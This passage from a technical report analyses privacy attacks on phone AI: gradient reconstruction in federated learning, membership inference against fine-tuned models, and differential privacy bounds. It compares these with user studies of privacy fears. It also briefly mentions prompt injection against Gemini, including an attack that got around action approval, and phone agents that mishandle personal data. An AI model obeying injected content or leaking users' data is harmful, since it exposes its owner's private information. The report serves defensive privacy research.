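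Kalikman and colleagues describe their results with noise as the first successful reconstructions in federated learning defended by differential privacy. That claim seems too strong, because differential privacy requires a cap on each contribution and an account of the total privacy loss as well as noise. In their own test, noise hardly affected the model's accuracy until it exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level in the table, so a defender could probably have used much more.

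All these experiments ran on the researchers' computers, and none used a keyboard model. The Gboard models of 2023 had an older design without the layers that the two newer attacks exploit. But Zhu and colleagues point out that the part of a language model that stores a list of numbers for each word gets a gradient only for words that occur in the training text. Someone who saw one phone's update to a Gboard model could therefore probably tell which words the owner had typed, though not in what order, and a single word such as "chemotherapy" can be sensitive on its own.

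### Combining and hiding updates

An attacker who sees only the sum of 6,500 updates has a much harder task. If each phone trained on one 16-token message, the sum would mix 104,000 tokens. The test for candidate tokens works only when there are fewer tokens than numbers in each of the model's internal lists, typically a few thousand. With more tokens than that, nearly every word in the vocabulary would pass the test.

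Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server compute the sum of the phones' updates without seeing the individual updates. In the standard version, each pair of phones shares random numbers, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks random, but the random numbers cancel out in the sum.

Xu and colleagues used secure aggregation for only two of the more than twenty Gboard models they described, because it made training noticeably slower. For the others, phone owners had to trust Google to combine their updates on its server without inspecting them.

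Secure aggregation is also weaker against a server that does not follow the protocol. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that a malicious server could still extract general patterns in the users' data from the combined gradients, and that the method does not stop the server from tampering with the final model. A malicious server can also send phones a model designed to make their updates reveal more. Kalikman and colleagues note that phones might detect this if they can audit the model.

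Google has since changed what Gboard sends. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) described federated learning as keeping raw typing data on the phone. In the system Daly and colleagues presented in September 2026, phones upload the training data itself, in encrypted form.

The data goes to an enclave, a part of a server's processor and memory that is isolated even from the server's operating system. Google's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* explains that the hardware produces a cryptographic fingerprint of the software inside, so outsiders can check which program is running. Before uploading, a phone running Gboard checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to process its data. A separate key service, also in enclaves, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. Google's staff should see only the results the programs release,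 with noise added.

This removes the target for the attacks on gradients, since no single phone's update ever reaches Google's staff. But anyone who broke into the enclave would get the typed text itself, without having to reconstruct it. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have known security limitations. The new system also draws on more people. In a comparison using a Japanese model, the old system trained on data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days.

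### Leaks from a fine-tuned model

Even if nobody intercepts the data in transit, the finished model may reveal some of it. Membership inference barely beats guessing on most large language models, mainly because each text has little effect on the weights. Fine-tuning uses far less data and often goes through it several times, so each text affects the weights more. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that studies have consistently found fine-tuned models much more vulnerable.

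An attacker can also compare the fine-tuned model with the model it came from:

score(x) = loss of the original model on x − loss of the fine-tuned model on x

A birthday greeting gets a low loss from both models, so its score is near zero. The sister's text about the alarm would get a high loss from the original model but a low loss from one trained on it, so its score would be high. The original model gives the attacker a ready-made reference, which someone attacking the vendor's original weights would lack. If a personal model started from an open model such as Gemma 4, anyone could download the reference.

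*LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested fifteen attacks, five of which used the original model in this way. It ran them on models fine-tuned with LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Even with conservative training settings, membership inference scored 0.775, compared with less than 0.7 for the strongest attack on models trained from scratch in realistic settings.

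LoRA may still leak less than fine-tuning all the weights, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* notes. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation in Meta's LLaMA-2 increased with the number of weights LoRA added, then levelled off.

A score of 0.775 means that a text from the training data ranks above a text from outside it 77.5% of the time. That is far too low to find a four-digit code, because about 2,250 of the 9,999 wrong codes would rank above the right one if they scored like ordinary texts from outside the training data. The risk would be greater if the owner had typed the code many times, or if the model had trained on the same few messages repeatedly.

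### A personal model that stays on the phone

A model fine-tuned on one person's messages is the extreme case of small data and repeated training. If it never leaves the phone, though, few people can attack it:

- Someone using the unlocked phone (class A3) could start sentences and see how the model completes them.
- An ordinary app (A1) could query the model only if the operating system allowed it to. Extending a personal model to other companies' apps would therefore create a new risk.
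- A forensic examiner (A4) could copy the weights after decrypting the phone or a backup that includes them, then run any test without limit.
- Malware (A6) could do the same if its permissions covered the model's files.
- A cloud operator (A5) would get nothing unless the phone uploaded the model, for example in a backup that the operator could read.

As with embeddings, a personal model would be useful to an attacker mainly after the owner had deleted the original messages, because deleting a text does not undo its effect on the model's weights. To remove that effect, the phone would have to discard the model or retrain it without the text. No one appears to have published an attack on a personal language model taken from someone's phone, so the size of this risk is unknown.

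Google's *Differential privacy semantics for ODP* concerns On-Device Personalization, an Android system for training models on phone data. The paper treats the owner's phone and the enclave as trusted and requires differential privacy for anything that leaves them. This rule is sensible against app developers and other outsiders, but it doesn't protect the owner from a partner who knows the passcode.

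### The limit that differential privacy sets

Let M be the whole training process, including its random noise. Let D be a dataset that includes one person's data, and D′ the same dataset without it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A small ε means that the person's data can hardly change the probability of any result. The δ allows for rare exceptions, and Google sets it at 10⁻¹⁰ for Gboard.

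The limit on membership inference follows directly. Whatever method an attacker uses, there is some set of trained models for which they would say "member". Call that set S. The true positive rate is the chance that training with the person's data produces a model in S, and the false positive rate is the chance that training without it does. Substituting these into the definition gives:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

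Suppose the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 1%, and δ is close enough to zero to ignore. At ε = 1, the true positive rate can be at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%. At ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit because a rate cannot exceed 100%. At this false positive rate, the formula stops being useful once ε passes about 4.6.

The limit holds for any attacker, even one with the model's weights, unlimited computing power and methods nobody has invented yet. The attacks in the previous sections show only what particular methods achieved.

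### The values Google reports

In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (February 2024), Xu and Zhang reported ε values between 0.994 and 13.69 for more than 30 Gboard models. They call ε = 1 a strong guarantee and ε = 10 a reasonable one. The last column applies the formula above.

| Gboard model | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
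|---|---|---|
| Portuguese in Brazil | 0.994 | 2.7% |
| Spanish in Spain, 2024 | 3.42 | 31% |
| Spanish in Spain, 2022 | 8.9 | No limit |
| Weakest guarantee in the 2024 report | 13.69 | No limit |

Calling ε = 10 reasonable may seem hard to defend when the formula gives no limit, but a single pair of ε and δ understates the protection. Google also reports its guarantees on another scale, zero-concentrated differential privacy, on which a smaller value ρ is again better. If the whole training run behaves like one release with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, a more exact limit applies:

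true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + √(2ρ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Spanish model from 2022 had ρ = 0.81, which gives a limit of about 15% at a 1% false positive rate. This is much weaker than a limit of 2.7%, but far better than no limit.

With Google's new system, Daly and colleagues reduced ρ for an English model from 0.641 to 0.215, which lowers the limit on this scale from about 12% to 5%. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed about as fast with the new model as with the old one.

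Google's privacy guarantee depends heavily on how many people speak a language, and it tends to be weaker for less common ones. For the Brazilian model, Google used more than 12,000 phones in each round and let each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues estimated that only 830,000 phones were available for Portuguese in Portugal. Some phones had to take part up to eight times, and ρ was 1.86.

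The unit of protection matters as much as ε. Gboard's guarantee covers everything one device contributes, which is the same as covering one user if that person has only one device. A record-level guarantee would cover only one message, so if the alarm code appeared in ten messages, an ε of 1 could grow to 10 for the code. Gboard's guarantee also weakens when several people type the same secret. If the owner and the sister had both typed the code, the ε protecting it would double.

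The guarantee does not cover the public web pages on which Google first trained the models.

### Statistics and synthetic text

Apple wants to know which Genmoji requests are popular without learning what any one person asked for. It polls phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics, checking whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on each phone. The phone sends either the true answer or a random one, and Apple sets the level of randomness so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can detect it.

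Here the phone adds the noise, so Apple's server never receives a reliable answer about anyone. As a simplified example, suppose a phone sends the true answer 75% of the time and the opposite 25% of the time. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who used the term as from someone who didn't, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. These values can add up, so ten separate answers about the same fact could raise the total ε to about 11.

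Longer texts need a different method because two people rarely write the same email. Apple generates synthetic emails, such as an invitation to play tennis, and sends their embeddings to participating phones. Each phone compares them with the embeddings of a few recent emails and reports, with noise, which synthetic email is closest. Apple learns which synthetic emails are most often the closest match and can generate more like them. The real emails and their embeddings stay on the phone, so Apple receives no embeddings of real emails that an attacker could invert to recover the text.

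Apple first used this method in test software and said that it would extend it to email summaries. Apple's *Learning with privacy at scale* describes an earlier system that also added noise on the phone and reached hundreds of millions of users. Apple's description of the Genmoji and email methods omits the value of ε and the number of questions each phone answers, so outsiders can't calculate a limit for them as they can for Gboard.

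Google fine-tunes the larger model behind Gboard's proofreading on synthetic text. According to Xu and Zhang's 2025 account, a language model generates imitation phone conversations without access to user data. Google then uses small models, trained on real typing with federated learning and differential privacy, to help estimate which of these conversations most resemble what people write. It gives those conversations more weight in fine-tuning.

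No user's text enters the larger model, and the differential privacy guarantee still holds because further processing of a protected result cannot weaken it. The guarantee does not cover anything the language model had already memorised from its own training data and might repeat in a synthetic conversation.

Google also collects some statistics through enclaves. Google's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how Gboard finds words that are becoming popular, and its *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a language model that runs inside an enclave to analyse how people use the Recorder app on Pixel phones. Unlike Apple's polling, this method sends encrypted personal data off the phone, and the data's privacy depends on the enclave as well as the noise.

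## Threats that phone users name, compared with the evidence

In studies of what people fear from AI, most answers concern what data companies collect, how long they keep it and who else gets it. Some chatbot users name prompt injection, and others describe a model repeating their words to a stranger, which training-data extraction could cause.

### Owners of AI phones

The study closest to this topic, *Understanding User Privacy Perceptions of GenAI Smartphones* (2026), interviewed 22 people and held a focus group about phones with generative AI built in. Participants worried about what data the phones collect, how safely the phones store it and how little control users have over it. Their concern grew once they learned how the phones work.

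That change could mean participants hadn't known facts that would reasonably worry anyone, such as which requests leave the phone. But a privacy researcher who explains such facts also hints that there is something to worry about. Concerns that participants raise afterwards are partly prompted, so they are weaker evidence of what owners fear on their own.

The three main concerns are about what happens to data rather than how an attacker gets it. For example, a stolen message would count as a failure of storage or control whether the thief used prompt injection or guessed the passcode.

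Interviews with 22 people cannot show how common a worry is. Counterpoint Research's *AI privacy and security scorecard 2026* draws on a survey of 12,225 phone users in six countries. The market research firm advises phone makers to let owners see when an agent is active and which data it uses, pause the agent, and approve sensitive actions. Requiring approval is also a defence against prompt injection, though Yair's attack on Gemini got around it.

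Bemmann, Windl and colleagues surveyed 100 people and interviewed 20 to find the fears behind privacy concerns (*European Users' In-Depth Privacy Concerns with Smartphone Data Collection*). The fears included financial loss, physical harm and manipulation. The study covers phone data in general, not AI assistants, but it suggests that people rarely mention attack techniques because their concern is losing money or being followed home.

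### Unease about a model that stays on the phone

Some people remain uncomfortable even when their data stays on the phone. In *I know my data doesn't leave my phone*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) installed a prototype phone-scam detector on the phones of 30 South Korean Android users aged 19 to 53. One small model turned speech into text and another judged whether the text looked like a scam. The models ran for only half of the participants, so the researchers could measure whether they slowed the phone. Android restricts call recording by other companies' apps, so the prototype analysed a stored audio clip instead of the live call.

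The researchers then explained in detail that the processing was local, and asked participants in group interviews whether they would install or recommend such an app. Most were willing to do one or the other. Five raised privacy concerns, and three of them found the idea of transcription itself unpleasant. Only one is quoted comparing it to being wiretapped, and that person began with "if I exaggerate a bit". The sentence in the paper's title seems to combine this remark with another participant's.

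Park and colleagues suspect that the worried participants did not fully understand on-device processing, and they recommend clearer messages about it. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because one of the five had correctly said that the app only converted conversations to text on the phone. A person can understand that and still object to a written record of a private call. If the app kept the transcript, a partner with the passcode or a forensic examiner could read it, and a notice about local processing would not prevent that.

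Participants did not mention any of the three attacks in the interviews the paper reports. They probably had little reason to, since the prototype's models could only transcribe and classify. An assistant that can also send messages might worry people for different reasons.

### What chatbot users write without being asked

The largest study of users' own words, *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025), is about chatbots. It draws on about 2.5 million posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, written between December 2022 and July 2024. A classifier picked out 30,240 posts about security or privacy, by 18,851 people. The researchers read 440 of these to list the concerns, then used GPT-4o to apply the list to the rest.

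| Concern | Share of the 30,240 posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform collects | 43.7% | ChatGPT seems to know the user's university |
| Security of platforms and apps | 28.9% | A bug shows the titles of other people's conversations |
| How the platform uses the data | 22.5% | The company trains models on chats or sells data to advertisers |
| Transparency and control | 11.1% | The opt-out setting has a new name that guides do not mention |
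| Privacy law | 9.6% | Doctors enter patients' details |
| How long the platform keeps the data | 9.5% | Deleting a chat may only hide it |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one post can raise several concerns. The classifier labeled about 99% of the forum's posts as unrelated to security or privacy, so the shares describe only a small minority of posts.

No researcher had questioned these people, so they named threats unprompted. Some used the term "prompt injection". Ali and colleagues quote one who thought many companies with early AI features were vulnerable to it, and another who wanted to stop customers from manipulating a business's chatbot. The second worry is about direct injection, which matters more to the business than to an ordinary phone owner.

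One post described an attack much closer to the courier email. Its writer suggested that someone could get a user to paste a malicious link into ChatGPT, whose code tool might then collect data and send it to an outside server. Ali and colleagues classified this as a software bug, so their categories may slightly undercount the people who have thought of indirect injection.

Users also worried that ChatGPT learns from what people type and could repeat it to others, a concern the researchers labeled "memorization". The quoted users mostly described the harm, in phrases such as "regurgitated to other users in some form". None of the six categories covers model inversion or determining whether a record was in the training data.

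The 28.9% for security also covers data breaches, bugs and insecure code written by AI, so it is not the share who fear prompt injection.

### Which of those concerns were right

Ali and colleagues checked the concerns against company documents, privacy policies and published research. They judged prompt injection and memorisation to be real, unresolved problems. Two other complaints were right when users made them but had since become outdated. OpenAI had fixed the bug that exposed conversation titles, and it no longer required people to give up their chat history to opt out of training.

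They classed two beliefs as misconceptions: that opting out of training led to worse features, and that ChatGPT read a phone's GPS location without permission. The second may still have come from a correct observation, since people can notice a real disclosure and blame the wrong mechanism. One person reported that ChatGPT had guessed the right town, and an IP address is often enough for that, as in the Gemini attacks.

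These verdicts apply only partly to phone assistants. Some Reddit users suspected ChatGPT of reading data from other apps on their devices. That would have been unusual for a chatbot website in 2023, but Siri AI is designed to do it. Many other posts were about employees pasting company secrets into a chatbot, which matters less for an assistant that mainly searches its owner's messages.

Concerns rose and fell with the news. Posts about privacy law increased when Italy banned ChatGPT, and posts about platform security increased after the conversation-title bug. The collection ends in July 2024, before researchers had demonstrated the calendar and notification attacks on Gemini, so a newer sample might contain more about indirect injection.

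The cautious users in the study often recommended running a model on one's own device, which protects against a cloud operator but not against prompt injection. Others had given up on protecting their data, and one wrote that it is "being harvested no matter what you do if you have a phone".

### What users want to know

Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, interviewed 21 Americans between August and October 2025. They advertised the study without mentioning security or privacy, and began with open questions about why people chose a tool. In response, seven participants brought up security or privacy. The interviewers then asked everyone about both topics and had 20 of them sketch the notices and settings they would like.

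Nine participants wanted to know who could access their data, and eight of them mentioned unknown third parties. Two asked whether something they had typed might later appear in answers to other people. One of these two wondered whether a chatbot would use a person's sessions about a legal problem to advise others. This concern is again the harm from memorisation, described without the technical name, and it came up in an interview about what information people wanted. The paper does not report any participant naming prompt injection or describing inversion.

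Participants had few good ways to judge a product's security. Fourteen chose a tool largely because it was popular, and ten of those took popularity as a sign of stronger protection. A popular product can still be vulnerable, even though it may well attract more scrutiny. Gemini was already popular when a calendar invitation could make it open a video call.

One participant said that after telling ChatGPT not to remember a session, he had no way to confirm that it had followed the instruction. The *FORGETMENOT* audit of commercial agents supports his doubt. Four participants wanted independent evaluations, and one imagined a website with a chart comparing companies' practices. Chung and Badhe's audit is a step toward this kind of evaluation, though it did not cover complete assistants.

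Most of these interviews were about chatbots. Thirteen of the 21 participants mainly used ChatGPT, three mainly used Amazon's Alexa+, and none named Siri as their main tool, although the study also counted AI features built into phones and speakers.

### Risky habits without a named fear

People can expose themselves to an attack they have never heard of. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 British adults in mid-2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. They asked about behaviour that would make known attacks possible, so the answers don't show which attacks people fear.

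| Behaviour | At work (601 people) | In leisure time (763 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the chatbot content that someone else had created | 39.3% | 34.9% |
| Connected it to another program | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Connected it to email | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Did both: outside content and a connected program | 12.0% | 8.3% |

The last row roughly describes two of Willison's three conditions, untrusted content and access to private data, although not every connected program holds private data. The share could be much higher on a phone, because Siri AI can search messages and mail that are already there, while a chatbot user has to upload a document or connect an inbox. The British figures are therefore a poor estimate of how many phone owners are exposed.

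Only 35.8% of the 906 regular users knew that companies could use their inputs to improve a model. Another 53.8% did not know, and 10.5% believed that companies did not do this. People who don't know that companies train models on chats are unlikely to worry about a model memorising theirs, so their not mentioning memorisation in an interview is weak evidence that they would accept the risk.

The table below sets out what the studies report about each attack.

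| Study | Prompt injection | Model inversion | Training-data inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding User Privacy Perceptions of GenAI Smartphones* | Not among the main concerns | Not among the main concerns | Not among the main concerns |
| Park and colleagues (scam detection) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ali and colleagues (Reddit) | Named unprompted by some users | Not reported | Harm described unprompted |
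| Cao and colleagues (interviews) | Not reported | Not reported | Harm described by two people, in answers about the information they wanted |
| Grosse and Ebert (survey) | Researchers asked about behaviour that enables it | Not asked | Researchers asked whether people knew about training |

### How an expert list differs

Security engineers list threats more systematically. LINDDUN, developed at KU Leuven in Belgium, is a method for finding privacy problems in a software design. Analysts diagram how data moves through the system and check each movement against seven types of threat, whose initials form the method's name. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to generative AI.

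The last column below pairs each type with the closest concern from the Reddit posts or the American interviews. The pairings are a judgement and do not come from Liao and colleagues.

| LINDDUN type | Meaning | Closest concern among users |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting pieces of data to learn more about someone | Profiles for advertisers, lenders or insurers |
| Identifying | Learning who someone is | A chatbot that knows the user's name and university |
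| Non-repudiation | A record ties a person to something they said or did | Chats handed to the authorities |
| Detecting | Working out from observation that someone is involved | An employer noticing that staff use AI tools |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, keeping or sharing too much | The largest category on Reddit |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | People do not know what happens to their data or cannot change it | Confusing settings and incomplete deletion |
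| Non-compliance | Breaking laws or good practice | Doubts about European privacy law and American health privacy law |

Liao and colleagues reviewed the research literature and sorted the leaks it describes by who gains access to what. Users had thought of something close to every type, but they explain the harm differently from the experts.

| Route of the leak | Share of papers | Relation to the three attacks |
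|---|---|---|
| The system collects or infers too much from the user | 13% | None needed |
| The system's outputs reveal data to a user | 45% | Mainly training-data inference |
| Fine-tuning brings out a model's earlier training data | 13% | Training-data extraction |
| An untrustworthy model leaks data from the application it is built into | 4% | None needed; the model itself is the problem |
| An agent exposes data to outside systems | 13% | Includes indirect prompt injection |
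| Internal computations reveal data | 24% | Includes model inversion |

Researchers and users focus on nearly opposite threats. Data collection is the leading concern on Reddit, but only 13% of the papers deal with a system that takes too much data from its user. Neither group necessarily has its priorities wrong. Researchers publish where there is something technical to discover, and there is little to discover when a company simply keeps too much data, so the number of papers on an attack is a poor measure of how likely it is.

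The phone example in the same paper gives some support to users' concerns. Liao and colleagues applied their framework to an assistant on a smartphone or laptop that operates apps, books travel, keeps memories and calls on agents in the cloud. Three analysts found 98 privacy threats, and two industry practitioners reviewed the list. Of the 98 threats, 89 fitted categories that LINDDUN already had, and only nine depended on the threat characteristics the researchers had added for generative AI.

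That count comes from analysing a design, so it does not measure how often each threat occurs or how much harm it does. One successful injection could do more harm than dozens of minor consent problems. The count also leaves out parts of the system that do not involve generative AI, such as usage statistics, which would probably have added more familiar threats.

The expert list includes some threats that users in these studies rarely raised. An assistant might invent a false fact about someone that other people then believe, or steer its owner's personal decisions. But LINDDUN covers only personal data, so it omits some Reddit users' fear that ChatGPT would steal a business idea.

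### Profiling needs no attack

If a phone owner lets a social media app see their photos and calendar, the app's maker can pass both to a language model and ask what they reveal. No one has to trick the model or extract anything from its weights, because it is doing what its operator wants. In Chung and Badhe's scheme, this is A1, an ordinary app with the permissions its user gave it.

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) measured how much such an app could learn. They built one called PRIVA-SEE, and 465 American adults installed it on their own iPhones and Android phones. The app requested access to contacts, location, photos, calendar events and, on iPhones, reminders. It uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the current location, and ten photos chosen as likely to be revealing.

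Two open models from Meta, with 70 and 90 billion weights, analysed the data on a university's servers rather than on the phone, taking under three minutes on average. Another step selected the five inferences that looked most sensitive, specific and accurate, and the app showed these to the participant.

About a quarter of the inferences concerned location, 17.4% money, 11.3% relationships, 8.5% medical conditions, 4.5% religion and 2.6% mental health. One participant confirmed an inference that they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and took a particular drug for it. Nearly a quarter of the inferences were about "you or someone close to you", so people close to the owner could lose some privacy without installing the app.

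Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 30.9% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. They rated the rest neither accurate nor inaccurate. Common mistakes included assuming that someone in a wealthy area was wealthy and attributing details of a relative's life to the owner. In one case, the horse rider in the photos was the participant's daughter.

Radway and colleagues call these figures a lower bound because an advertising company would have more data and computing power. That is plausible for the amount a company could learn, but less certain for the accuracy rate. PRIVA-SEE could choose its five best guesses about each person, while a company that wanted to know everyone's income would have to guess even when the evidence was weak. Some inferences were also general enough to fit many people, and the researchers did not check how often participants would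 have accepted an inference made about somebody else.

The same problem affects the comparison with data brokers. In an earlier study, brokers were right about people's gender and age group 24.4% of the time, but they had to answer a set question, so the two numbers do not show that PRIVA-SEE was twice as good.

Even so, ten photos and a calendar could reveal a diagnosis. Some of the most damaging results needed hardly any inference. The app found identity cards, payment cards and screenshots of text messages among the photos, and it reported one person's car insurance policy number.

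### What people did with the knowledge

Participants rated how comfortable they would be sharing their calendar, contacts, photos and location with an app, before and after using PRIVA-SEE. Comfort fell for all four, most for photos and least for contacts, which people had been reluctant to share from the start. In response to a final open question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not. Thirteen people said they had become more comfortable.

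Participants stated these intentions a few minutes after a surprising experience, and Radway and colleagues did not check whether anyone later changed a setting. Participants may also have guessed which answer a privacy researcher would like. About half of the eligible people declined to take part, though participants scored about as high on a standard measure of privacy concern as people in earlier studies.

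Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One participant, whose income PRIVA-SEE had overestimated, worried about what the tax authority or a burglar might do with the mistake. When an accurate inference bothered people, it was usually because the subject was sensitive. Making profiles less accurate to protect privacy might therefore upset some of the people it was meant to help.

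The study also shows that running an assistant locally does not by itself make a phone safe. Apple can keep its search index on the device, but an app with permission to read the calendar can still upload the calendar. Tests of Siri or Gemini would not detect this leak. Agents can cause similar problems without an attacker. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang et al., 2026) reports that agents operating phone apps can mishandle personal data during harmless tasks, and many of these agents also send screenshots to cloud models.

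### Whether rewriting hides personal traits

One possible defence is to change the text before anyone else sees it. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy Against Large Language Model-Based Inference Attacks* (2025) tested whether language models could still detect a writer's emotions after the text had been through the iPhone, iPad and Mac feature that rewrites text and adjusts its tone. The researchers considered the approach promising, but their datasets were early and made for the study, and emotion is only one of the things a model might infer.

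Rewriting seems much less likely to hide facts. "I can't come on Thursday because I have chemotherapy" reveals an illness in any style. A tool that removed the mention of illness would also remove the explanation the message was meant to give. Rewriting an email also wouldn't affect the photos, calendar and contacts that PRIVA-SEE used.

Writing Tools may also send the text to Apple's cloud first, as it did with custom instructions in tests by Dittmar and colleagues. An owner who used a custom instruction to hide something from a correspondent would have sent the original text to Apple's servers, though under Private Cloud Compute's protections.

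### Users' fears matched to causes

The table lists the main concerns from these studies. Ordinary practices could cause nearly all of them, and several don't require an attack on a model. The last column gives the setting of the closest evidence, since much of it does not come from a model running on a phone.

| What users fear | Attack that could cause it | Ordinary practice that could cause it | Where the evidence comes from |
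|---|---|---|---|
| A company collects too much | None needed | An assistant sends more messages or screenshots to the cloud than the task requires | Phone agents using cloud models |
| Someone builds a profile of them | None needed | An app uploads data that its permissions cover and asks a model to analyse it | PRIVA-SEE, on a university's servers |
| Strangers read their messages | Indirect prompt injection | A company stores conversations, and a conventional breach or bug exposes them | Injection: mainly Gemini's cloud model, with small amounts of data; bug: ChatGPT's cloud service |
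| A chatbot repeats their words to other people | Training-data extraction | A company trains models on users' chats | Cloud and open models; not shown for private messages in a phone assistant |
| Deleted data survives | Model inversion of a leftover embedding, or training-data inference | A company or phone keeps copies, or hides a chat instead of erasing it | Inversion: cloud encoders and researchers' computers; hidden memories: commercial agents |
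| The assistant knows where they are | Prompt injection that opens a web page | An app has location permission, or a service reads the internet address | Injection: Gemini's cloud model on Android |
| The phone listens to private calls | None needed | An app transcribes calls, even if the text stays on the phone | Small on-device models, tested with recorded audio |
| Privacy settings do not work | Prompt injection that changes saved memory | Sharing is on by default, or the settings are hard to understand | Injection: Gemini's cloud model; settings: mostly ChatGPT |
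| Someone manipulates or defrauds them | Prompt injection that alters an answer | Advertisers use profiles to influence what people buy | Injection: Gemini's cloud model; forced output also shown on Apple's on-device model |
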